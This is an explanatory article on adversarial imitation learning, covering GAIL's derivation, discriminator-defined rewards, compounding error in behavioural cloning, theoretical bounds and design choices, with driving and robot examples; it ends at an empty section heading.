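# Adversarial imitation learning and objectives defined by a discriminator

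## What does it mean for a learned discriminator to define success?

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training a program, the learner, to behave like a demonstrator. The demonstrator may be any person, animal or program whose behaviour has been recorded. Designers train a second program, the discriminator, to tell the recorded behaviour from the learner's own. The learner scores well when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. This replaces the hand-written numerical score that often defines the goal in other learning systems. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) introduced GAIL, the best-known method of the family.

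When a driver steers round a box that has fallen on the road, the *state* is the situation at one moment, here the car's position and speed and the location of the box. The *action* is what the driver does, such as turning the wheel ten degrees to the left. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or sets the odds of each possible action, in every state. A *reward* is a number that says how good one step was, and a reinforcement learning program tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward overall. A *demonstration* is a record of the task as the demonstrator performed it. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) defines it as the sequence of states and actions that results when a policy interacts with its environment.

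The record shows that the driver passed the box on the left, but not why, and it contains no reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the learner's task as doing about as well as the demonstrator on a reward function that the learner never observes.

### Writing the reward by hand

The obvious alternative to a learned discriminator is to write the reward by hand. A designer might take off a hundred points for touching the box and add one for every metre of progress. A car trained on this reward has no reason to leave a cyclist any room, because the reward has no term for cyclists. If the designer adds one, they must decide how many metres of progress a near miss is worth, and the answer may change in the rain. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in autonomous driving, aims such as safety and efficiency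 conflict, the right balance depends on region, weather and type of road, and there is no robust way to evaluate a given reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple sanity checks, applied them to reward functions that specialists had used in earlier research on self-driving, and found flaws that they call near-universal.

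Most people who could not write such a function can still drive around a box. This is the standard argument for imitation. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) makes it for robots in general, arguing that people know how to demonstrate tasks they do not know how to program.

### Copying the recorded actions

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use a demonstration. The designers treat each recorded action as the correct output for the state in which it was taken, then fit the policy by ordinary supervised learning. The policy succeeds to the extent that it chooses the recorded action in each recorded state. Osa and colleagues describe an early success, ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University project from the late 1980s. Its network took in an image of 30 by 32 units, passed it through a single hidden layer of five units, and learned to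 steer well enough to drive across North America.

Behavioral cloning is weak in states that the record leaves out. Suppose the cloned driver turns the wheel slightly too little. The car is now closer to the box than the demonstrator ever came, and the record doesn't show what to do there, so the next action is likely to be worse. This problem is called compounding error, and Ross and Bagnell bounded the damage in 2010. If the policy errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states and the task lasts T steps, the policy may make as many as T²ε mistakes when it runs on its own. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. With 300 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes on the demonstrator's states is 0.3, but the bound allows 90 when the policy runs on its own.

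Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw the effect in two video games. In a racing game on a track that floats in space, they trained a kart to imitate a person's steering. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and did not help the kart learn to recover. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner had never been in that position and its demonstrations did not include a way out.

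The proposed remedy is DAgger, in which the learner acts, the demonstrator gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with these answers added to the data. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. But the demonstrator has to be available to answer, and a driver may find it hard to say what she would have done in a skid she would never have got into.

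Compounding error can be less severe than T² suggests, depending on the choice of loss. Foster and colleagues showed that when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the recorded action, the number of demonstrations needed can be independent of the length of the task, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the set of candidate policies is not too rich. Their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game agreed with the theory.

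Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, then proved a much more pessimistic result for continuous actions, such as steering angles, as opposed to discrete ones, such as key presses. They constructed control problems in which every smooth, deterministic imitator accumulates error that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system damps out disturbances. The results are compatible. Foster and colleagues' argument requires a kind of closeness to the demonstrator that a learner cannot in general achieve when the demonstrator is deterministic and its actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe a worst case, and the simulated walker was evidently not one.

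Compounding error can also be reduced without a discriminator. Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions at a time helps, as does using policies with richer randomness, and that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the same remedies. Compounding error is still a reason to look beyond cloning, but a weaker one than it seemed when GAIL appeared.

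Letting the learner practise addresses the cause of the problem, because the learner then encounters its own mistakes during training. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that GAIL does not need a demonstrator on call but does need a great deal of trial and error, which is risky on a physical machine and computationally demanding in simulation. Practice also brings back the original difficulty, because a learner that reaches states outside the recorded demonstrations needs some reward there, explicit or implicit, and the demonstrations do not supply one.

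### Inferring the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* states the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. If the driver swings wide of the box, the task is to find a reward under which swinging wide was the best thing to do. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) contrasts cloning, which learns *how* the demonstrator acts, with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to learn *why*. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, however, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can still find a policy that performs close to the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own unknown reward, even though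 it may never recover that reward. Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also take a lot of computation, because they have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they revise their guess at the reward. They return a reward that explains the behaviour, and somebody must still derive a policy from it.

### The adversarial game

The idea of using a trained judge as the source of the learning signal became famous through pictures. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted a network that produces new images resembling those in a collection. They compared their arrangement, the generative adversarial network or GAN, to a contest between counterfeiters and police. A generator turns random numbers into samples. A discriminator, D, receives a sample x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both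 play for a single quantity:

V = (average of log D(x) over real samples) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples)

The discriminator is trained to maximize V. Both logarithms are at most zero, so V reaches zero only if D returns 1 for every real sample and 0 for every fake. The generator is trained to minimize V, which it can do only through the second term, by producing samples that D rates as likely to be real.

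Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The program draws a batch of fakes and a batch of real samples and adjusts the discriminator slightly to raise V. Then it draws fresh fakes and adjusts the generator slightly to lower V, using the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how each fake would have to change to look more real. Early in training, when the fakes are poor and D scores them near zero, this gradient nearly vanishes, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator should maximise log D(x) on its fakes instead. This keeps the game's resting point the same and gives the generator a much stronger gradient.

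What does the best possible discriminator look like? Hold the generator fixed and consider one sample x. Write p_data(x) for how often x turns up in the real data, and p_generator(x) for how often the generator produces it. (For continuous data these are densities.) The contribution of x to V is

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_generator(x) · log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_generator(x)/(1 − D(x)), and hence

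D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_generator(x))

So the ideal discriminator compares only frequencies. In driving, a sample is a state together with an action. If cars steer hard left half a metre from the box in 6 per cent of the recorded moments and in 2 per cent of the learner's, D is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75, and the learner should steer this way more often. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) says that wherever D is large "the model density is too low", and that the generator improves by moving its samples towards higher values of D.

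When the generator matches the data exactly, the two frequencies agree for every x, and D is 1/2 everywhere. Half of the samples the discriminator receives are real, and nothing distinguishes them from the generated ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the generator's best result. With the ideal D, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they coincide. The proof assumes networks of unlimited flexibility and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every round. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the discriminator for one step per generator step. They warned that a generator trained too long against a stale discriminator can collapse onto too few kinds of output, a failure now called mode collapse.

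This is an odd definition of success because an action's score depends on how often the learner takes it relative to the demonstrators. Steering hard left near the box scores 0.75 when the learner does it a third as often as they do, 0.5 when it does it equally often, and 0.25 when it does it three times as often. The formula doesn't include avoiding the box. If the recorded drivers clip it once in a hundred runs, a perfect imitator does too, and a car that never touched it would fall short. An output of 1/2 is also weaker evidence of success than it looks, since a discriminator that has learned nothing, or can't detect how two behaviours differ, also returns 1/2.

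### Turing Learning

Wei Li, Melvin Gauci and Roderich Groß, then at the University of Sheffield, proposed a version of this idea in 2013, before Goodfellow and colleagues, and designed it for behaviour from the start. *Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) gives the full account and describes GANs as "independently invented" but essentially the same idea. The method evolves two populations of programs, models and classifiers. Models imitate the system under study, and a model's fitness is the share of classifiers it fools. Classifiers observe both the system and the models, and a classifier's fitness is its average success rate on genuine and counterfeit samples. Both populations improve through selection and mutation, whereas a GAN uses gradients.

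A learned discriminator is meant to replace a measure of similarity chosen in advance. Fitting a model to behaviour normally requires such a measure, for instance the squared difference between two movements. Li and colleagues proved that, for their problem, minimising squared error gives the wrong answer. They studied small wheeled robots that gather into a cluster by following a simple rule. A robot that sees no other robot backs up along a circle, and one that sees another spins on the spot. The rule is fully described by four numbers, the speeds of two wheels in two situations. The observer does not know what each robot sees at a given moment, so two robots with identical rules will often be doing different things at the same time. Squared error penalises this mismatch and is smallest when the model predicts the average. The left wheel's true speed is −0.7 when the robot sees nothing,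 which is about 91 per cent of the time, and 1.0 otherwise. The average is −0.55, and the squared-error method settled on about −0.54 for both situations. Similarly, if half the drivers in our example pass the box on the left and half on the right, the path with the least squared error runs through the middle.

The evolved classifiers did far better. Over 30 simulated runs, the average errors in the four speeds were between 0.01 and 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. With ten physical robots, eight following the true rule and two trying out models, the errors were between 0.01 and 0.08. A swarm of 40 robots running the inferred rule clustered much as the originals did. But when Li and colleagues took the classifiers that scored best against the current models in simulation and tested them on a wide range of models, they recognised only 62 to 80 per cent of behaviours correctly, apparently because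 they had specialised in the few remaining models.

Li and colleagues call the method metric-free, which is fair for the comparison itself. But they chose what the classifiers would observe, which was a robot's forward speed and turning speed over ten seconds, and they acknowledge that the method cannot learn any characteristic of the system that does not affect those observations. The clustering rule used for the demonstrations was also the winner of a computer search that the researchers had set up. This leaves open whether the models' objective came from the researchers, who designed the contest between models and classifiers, or from whatever produced the recorded behaviour.

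With robots, one can at least open the file and compare four numbers. No such file exists for a human driver, so the designers may have little evidence of success beyond a discriminator that can no longer distinguish the learner's behavior from the human's. The mathematics of the ideal game does not settle whether a learner that reaches this point behaves as people do when the networks are those trained in practice.

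## How does generative adversarial imitation learning work, and what does it optimise?

The game that Goodfellow and colleagues designed treats each picture separately, but actions can't be treated this way because each one changes the state in which the next happens. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon therefore compared how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each combination of state and action over a whole run. They derived this comparison, and so the method's objective, from inverse reinforcement learning.

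### The occupancy measure

The *occupancy measure* of a policy π says how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s | π)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that it is in state s at step t. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a car is certain to be beside the box at step 2 and at no other step. That state has a weight of 0.9², or 0.81. If the car steers left there 60 per cent of the time, the pair "beside the box, steer left" has an occupancy of 0.486.

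Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped. For any cost function c that depends on the state and the action, the expected total cost of a policy π is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) · c(s,a) over all state-action pairs, where ρ_π is the policy's occupancy measure. A learner with the demonstrator's occupancy measure therefore has the same expected total cost as the demonstrator under every such cost function, including the demonstrator's own, even if that function is unknown.

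The measure also determines the policy, since dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over all actions in s gives π(a|s). No other policy that depends only on the current state has the same measure. But a learner cannot choose just any measure, because the visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow from the states that lead to it.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to matching

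The derivation begins with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a version of the inverse problem that prefers random policies to predictable ones where the cost leaves a choice. Given a cost function c, the ordinary reinforcement learning problem is to find the policy that minimises −H(π) + E_π[c]. E_π[c] is the expected total cost. H(π), the causal entropy, is the discounted sum of −log π(a|s) that the policy accumulates on average, and it is large when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. The inverse problem is to find the cost function that makes the demonstrator look best against its strongest rival:

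maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min_π ( −H(π) + E_π[c] ) − E_πE[c]

The demonstrator's policy is π_E, and ψ is a regulariser, a penalty that the designers choose to place on cost functions. Ho and Ermon allow any function of state and action as a candidate cost, so without a regulariser the procedure could fit chance patterns in a finite set of demonstrations.

Now suppose someone solves the inverse problem and then runs reinforcement learning on the cost it returns. Ho and Ermon proved that these two stages together yield the policy that solves a single problem:

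minimise over π: −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_πE)

The difference ρ_π − ρ_πE lists, for every state-action pair, how much more or less often the learner visits it than the demonstrator does. The function ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, turns this list into one number:

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_πE) = max over c of [ Σ (ρ_π − ρ_πE) · c − ψ(c) ]

This is the maximum, over all cost functions, of the learner's total cost minus the demonstrator's, minus the penalty on the cost function. The policy is trained to reduce this maximum, and the term −H(π) favours the more random of the policies that do so about equally well.

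The proof relies on the combined expression being convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost. The expression therefore has a saddle point, a policy and a cost where changing either one alone brings no improvement. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost at this point, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy. An algorithm can also search for the policy directly, without solving a complete reinforcement learning problem each time it revises the cost.

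The choice of ψ determines how closely the policy must match the demonstrator. If ψ is constant, any mismatch lets the gap grow without limit, so the policy must match the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. This is useless on real data, because a few dozen recorded drives include almost none of the possible states, and an exact match would forbid the learner to enter the rest. Alternatively, ψ can allow only cost functions that are weighted sums of a few features fixed in advance, such as speed and distance from the kerb. This gives the apprenticeship learning of Abbeel and Ng, which copes with large problems but compares only the averages of those features. If no weighted sum explains what the demonstrator did, the learner may fail to imitate it.

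Ho and Ermon proposed a regulariser that admits any cost function, so long as it is negative everywhere. Its penalty is −c − log(1 − e^c), averaged over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. The formula looks arbitrary until one writes the cost as c = log(1 − D), where D lies between 0 and 1. The penalty is then −log(1 − D) − log D. Put this into the definition of ψ*, and the demonstrator's two terms in log(1 − D) cancel, which leaves

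ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_πE) = max over D of [ Σ ρ_πE · log D + Σ ρ_π · log(1 − D) ]

GAIL has the same structure as a GAN, with state-action pairs in place of images. Finding the cost function that best separates the learner from the demonstrator amounts to training a classifier to tell their state-action pairs apart. The best classifier is D(s,a) = ρ_πE / (ρ_πE + ρ_π), where ρ_πE and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the learner. The maximum of the classifier's objective is, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two measures. The learner minimises this divergence minus λH(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy and the designers choose the weight λ.

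The original paper defines D the opposite way, as the probability that a pair came from the learner, so its log D is log(1 − D) here.

### The training loop

The designers supply recorded trajectories (the sequence of states and actions in each run) and two neural networks with random weights, a policy and a discriminator. Each training round has three steps.

1. The current policy runs in the environment, and the program stores the states and actions that result.
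2. The program adjusts the discriminator by one gradient step, which raises D on the demonstrator's pairs and lowers it on the new ones.
3. The program gives each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D), using the updated discriminator, and adjusts the policy by one step of reinforcement learning.

Ho and Ermon updated the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each step. This limit matters because the estimates behind each step are noisy, and a large step in the wrong direction can ruin a good policy.

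In an image GAN, the program can adjust the generator by following the discriminator's gradient. It generally can't do this for a policy that drives a car, because the road and the car's physics determine how each action leads to the next state, and the program has no formula for them that it could differentiate. The policy therefore receives the discriminator's output only as a reward, one number for each step. The program adds up the rewards that followed each action and makes the action more likely if the total was better than usual. The reward doesn't show how the action should have differed, so the learner has to find out by trying others.

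Training this way is slow, but it counters compounding error because each action is judged partly by the rewards that follow it. When driving, for example, a sharp correction to the right may look unlike anything in the demonstrations and earn a low reward. But if it returns the car to states the demonstrator often visited, the later rewards can outweigh that loss. Behavioural cloning cannot credit an action for the states it leads to.

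Neither the policy's score nor the discriminator's is a good measure of progress. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* points out, the discriminator's task gets harder as the policy improves, while improvements in the discriminator make it harder for the policy to get reward. The policy can therefore improve for hours while its average reward barely changes.

### One state, two actions

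A world with one state and two actions, A and B, is enough to show the whole mechanism. The demonstrator picks A 80 per cent of the time. We assume that the discriminator reaches its optimum after each policy change and that λ is zero.

| Policy's share of A | D(A) | D(B) | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.956 | 0.336 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
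| 90% | 0.471 | 0.667 | 0.636 | 1.099 |

A policy that starts by picking A 50 per cent of the time picks it less often than the expert, who picks it 80 per cent of the time. D(A) is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.615, and the reward for A, −ln(1 − 0.615), is much higher than the reward for B, so the policy shifts towards A. If it overshoots to 90 per cent, B has the higher reward and the policy shifts back. At 80 per cent, both actions have a reward of ln 2, about 0.693, and the policy stops shifting.

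The rewards have to keep changing. If the designers stopped training the discriminator after the first row, A would always get a higher reward than B, and reinforcement learning would train the policy to pick A every time. That policy would be further from the demonstrator than one that picks A 70 per cent of the time, but the discriminator would score it higher.

### The experiments of 2016

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks and compared it with behavioural cloning and two forms of apprenticeship learning with fixed features. Three of the tasks were long-standing benchmarks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used a physics simulator, and the hardest was Humanoid, a body with 17 controls that has to learn to walk. Each recorded trajectory had about 50 state-action pairs, and most of the physics tasks used between 4 and 25 trajectories.

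The demonstrators, which the paper calls experts, were programs. Ho and Ermon had trained them with TRPO on the hand-written cost functions that come with the tasks, and they used the same functions to score the imitators. The table gives average scores; higher is better.

| Task and number of trajectories | Random policy | Demonstrator | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
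| HalfCheetah, 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Ant, 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid, 240 | 123 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher, 4 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher, 18 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

On the physics tasks other than Reacher, GAIL reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance with almost every amount of data. On Humanoid it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data, while behavioural cloning never reached 60 per cent. Apprenticeship learning did about as well as GAIL on Hopper but worse than a random policy on Ant, so its fixed features suited only some of the simulated bodies.

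On Reacher, however, in which a jointed arm moves its tip to a target, cloning did better than GAIL. With four trajectories, GAIL did worse than random. A small entropy weight raised its average score from −67 to −32, still well below cloning's.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice in the environment. On the Humanoid task, the learner trained for 1,500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 75 million pairs in all. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as much practice as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the hand-written cost functions. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) gives two reasons for needing this much practice. First, TRPO discards each batch of experience after one update. Second, the policy, the discriminator and a critic that predicts future reward all learn at the same time, and they can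 destabilise one another unless each update is small.

These results established that GAIL can recover, from a short record, a skill that was originally learned using a hand-written cost. They are weaker evidence that the learner behaves like its demonstrator, because a different way of walking that works equally well would earn the same score. On Humanoid, the learner outscored its demonstrator by some 600 points, whereas a perfect imitator would have tied, though scores vary enough between runs that this difference means little. None of the demonstrators were people, so the experiments contain no evidence about human behaviour.

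### The link to energy-based models

An *energy-based model* assigns every possible object a number, its energy, and makes objects with lower energy more probable: p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. The constant Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all objects, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a model of this kind, in which the objects are trajectories and the energy is their cost. A trajectory whose cost is one unit higher is about 2.7 times less likely, so the demonstrator can make mistakes but seldom makes high-cost ones. Summing over every possible trajectory is infeasible, so practical methods estimate Z from trajectories that a policy generates.

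Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that a certain kind of GAN carries out this estimate exactly. Most picture generators offer no way to compute how likely they were to produce a given picture. For a policy this is easy, since one multiplies the probabilities of its choices along the trajectory. Call the result q(τ). (The environment's own probabilities appear in every term and cancel.) Finn and colleagues built it into the discriminator:

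D(τ) = p_c(τ) / (p_c(τ) + q(τ)), where p_c(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z

Only the cost c and the constant Z remain to be learned. Training this discriminator as an ordinary classifier updates c in the same way as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the Z that minimises classification error is the usual sampling estimate of that constant. If the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), it equals −c(τ) − log q(τ), apart from a constant. Maximising the average reward therefore favours low cost and high entropy, which is the policy's objective in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

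GAIL pursues a closely related objective with a discriminator of no particular form. Finn and colleagues point out that the cost then stays implicit in the discriminator and cannot be recovered. In the two-action example, D is 1/2 for both actions at the end of training, so it no longer reflects the demonstrator's preference for A. The designers keep the policy and discard the discriminator. In Finn and colleagues' version, the optimal c depends only on the demonstrator. They expected this to make training steadier but ran no experiments to test it. This does not establish whether c is the demonstrator's real cost or whether it is useful elsewhere.

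*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Roy and colleagues, 2020) builds the discriminator out of two policies, the current one and one that is still learning. When this discriminator reaches its optimum, the learning policy is the demonstrator's, so no separate reinforcement learning step is needed. The first version of the method compares whole trajectories, as Finn and colleagues did, whereas GAIL compares single state-action pairs. The difference can matter with human data. Suppose half the drivers on a road pass two boxes on the left, and the other half pass both on the right. A policy that tosses a coin at each box has the same occupancy measure as the drivers, provided the state does not include the earlier choice. In half of its runs, the policy changes sides between the boxes, which no driver did, but a discriminator that receives only single state-action pairs cannot detect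 this.

### What the guarantees require

GAIL's derivation leads to an exact match with the demonstrator only under ideal conditions. The equivalence with inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator's true occupancy measure is known, which would require unlimited data. As in GANs, the Jensen-Shannon divergence appears only when the discriminator is unrestricted and optimal. The policy equals the demonstrator's only if training reaches the exact saddle point and λ is zero.

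If the divergence does become small, performance follows. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) assumes an optimal discriminator and bounds the difference in total reward between demonstrator and learner:

difference ≤ (2√2 · R_max / (1 − γ)) · √D_JS

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the task. With γ at 0.99 and R_max at 1, a policy can collect a total discounted reward of at most 100. At a divergence of 0.01, where the maximum is about 0.69, the bound still allows a loss of 28. The bound is loose, but it grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

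In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) proved a bound for cloning that grows with the square of the length, and they constructed a task in which the error does grow that fast. They add that this does not make GAIL better overall. The two bounds start from different errors: cloning's counts mistakes only in the demonstrator's states, while GAIL's also covers the states that the learner reaches by itself, so it already includes any compounding. GAIL has to reduce that larger error through practice, and the bound does not guarantee that it will. Later results by Foster and colleagues, under which cloning may avoid this quadratic growth altogether, narrow the contrast further.

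With finite data, an unrestricted discriminator can overfit. Positions and steering angles are continuous, so no two recorded moments are exactly the same. A flexible enough discriminator could memorise the recorded moments and return 1 for each of them and 0 for everything else, including a second batch of driving by the same demonstrator. This is why the Jensen-Shannon divergence may fail to generalise from samples, however many there are.

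Xu and colleagues analysed GAIL using the *neural network distance*, which is the largest difference in average output that any discriminator of a given class can produce between two distributions. Estimates of this distance improve with more samples, and they improve faster when the class is simple. But a simple class detects fewer differences, so two policies can be at distance zero for a small network and still behave quite differently. Xu and colleagues conclude that closing the gap in reward between the learned policy and the expert requires a richer class. In practice, GAIL reduces the differences that the discriminator network chosen by its designers can represent.

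Even with unlimited data and networks, training may not settle where it should. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) wrote the changes in discriminator and policy during training as differential equations. At the desired end point, D is 1/2 everywhere and the policy is the demonstrator's. The discriminator's equation gives zero there, but the policy's does not, because the entropy term still pushes the policy towards more random choices. In the two-action world with λ at 0.1, the policy comes to rest at about 76 per cent A instead of 80. With λ at zero, the desired end point is a resting point, but the discriminator and policy may still circle round it. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher, so the entropy term cannot explain all the instability that people meet with GAIL.

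Luo and colleagues took their remedy from control engineering. One correction pulls D towards 1/2, and another cancels the push from the entropy term. They proved that, with these corrections, training converges to the desired end point from any start close enough to it, but only for one-step runs. The correction to the policy also requires the demonstrator's action probabilities, which are what the learner is supposed to find. The version they ran corrects only the discriminator, by penalising the squared distance between D and 1/2, and it has no guarantee even for one-step runs.

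Luo and colleagues still got good results when they added the penalty to a variant of GAIL that reuses old experience and tested it on five simulated tasks with four demonstrations each. Training converged five times faster on Hopper, and the score fluctuated about a tenth as widely on Ant. They also measured how far the states the learner visited were from the demonstrator's, which is closer to a test of likeness than the score is. By the end of training, the penalty had more than halved this distance on all five tasks. In a separate comparison with the original GAIL, the penalty raised the average score on Ant from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with 2,408 for the demonstrator, but plain cloning did at least as well as the improved GAIL on the other four tasks. The penalty favours a discriminator output of 1/2 whatever the data, so that output becomes even weaker evidence of a match.

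Part of the instability may come from the reward formula. According to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), GAIL gives a positive reward even for state-action pairs typical of near-random behaviour, which makes the learning signal noisy.

Recent theory has focused on how much data adversarial imitation needs to keep the shortfall in reward within a chosen level ε. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) studies a method that also learns a model of the environment. In the worst case, this method needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations and 1/ε² practice runs, so halving ε takes about four times as many of each. It needs fewer when there is little randomness. Behavioural cloning with a suitable loss has the same worst-case rate in demonstrations and needs no practice runs. If the demonstrator is deterministic,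 the rate for cloning improves to 1/ε, so halving ε takes about twice as many demonstrations.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, reduced both requirements for adversarial imitation to 1/ε, even for demonstrators that act at random. Their algorithm penalises large learned rewards and penalises the policy for deviating from a reference policy. If the reference picks every action equally often, the second penalty amounts to GAIL's entropy term. The two penalties add curvature to the objective, which makes sampling errors cancel faster.

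The proof requires that the learner's function class can represent every value estimate that can arise, and that the algorithm explores deliberately by treating uncertain actions as promising. The bound on the number of practice runs grows with the fifth power of the task's length. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the policies of the training run, whereas practitioners would normally keep the last one.

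The main limitation of this result is that ε measures only the distance from the optimum of the penalised objective. Zhou and colleagues state that the rate does not carry over to ordinary imitation, for which known lower bounds rule it out in general. Their ε leaves out errors like the one in the two-action world, where the policy solves the penalised problem perfectly but stays at 76 per cent instead of 80, even with more demonstrations.

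## Which parts of the objective do the designers choose?

In each round of training, GAIL converts the discriminator's output into the reward −log(1 − D). Ho and Ermon chose this formula, which does not come from the demonstrations, and other designers have chosen different ones. Designers also decide what information the discriminator receives, how large it is and how strongly to regularize it. They decide how to handle the reward when a run ends, how heavily to discount future rewards, and whether to add a hand-written reward for the task. Orsini and colleagues compared more than 50 such choices in a large study. Any of these choices can change which behaviour earns the most reward, even when the demonstrations stay the same.

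### What the discriminator receives

Suppose a box lies on a stretch of road in one drive out of ten, and the recorded drivers swerve only when it is there. The designers give the discriminator the car's position and steering angle but not the location of the box. A policy that swerves at random in one drive out of ten, regardless of the box, then produces the same positions and steering angles as often as the drivers do. D is 1/2 everywhere, so the policy has met the objective, although it hits nine boxes out of ten. If the designers add the box's location to the inputs, the same policy scores badly against the same recordings. Adding inputs can also do harm, because the discriminator may then use an irrelevant detail to tell the policy from the drivers.

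*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes such a case in Klask, a table game in which each player steers a peg to hit a ball. The discriminator received one state and one action at a time, with no history. The learner played poorly, even though the discriminator's loss and accuracy suggested a close imitation. The loss settled at about 0.68, near the ln 2 (0.693) of a discriminator that always returns 1/2, and the accuracy at 55 to 60 per cent. To find out what the discriminator had learned, the researchers varied only the distance between peg and ball in recorded states. The discriminator's score followed the distance in perfect rank order but stayed within a narrow range. The researchers suspect that the discriminator could tell the learner from the player it imitated by the size of their actions alone, and they propose giving it a history of observations.

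### The discriminator's size and structure

An unrestricted discriminator can overfit, so designers have to limit it somehow. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* tests how much the kind of limit matters by training GAIL on three small video games under five settings. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator's score, GAIL averaged 0.85 with no limit, 0.76 with weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, and 0.73 with either a penalty on steep changes in the output or a bonus for uncertain outputs. It averaged 0.32 with spectral normalisation, a stricter cap on how fast the output can change with the input. This may be because a discriminator with a nearly flat output gives almost the same reward to good and bad play.

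Designers can also build assumptions into the discriminator. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a relative of GAIL that tries to recover a reward one can use again elsewhere. As *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) explains, its discriminator contains an estimate g of the reward, an estimate h of how much reward is still to come from a state, and the discount factor γ. These combine into

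f = g + γ · h(next state) − h(current state)

and D is e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the policy's own probability of the action. The discount factor, which appears nowhere in the recordings, is therefore part of the classifier.

### From the discriminator's output to a reward

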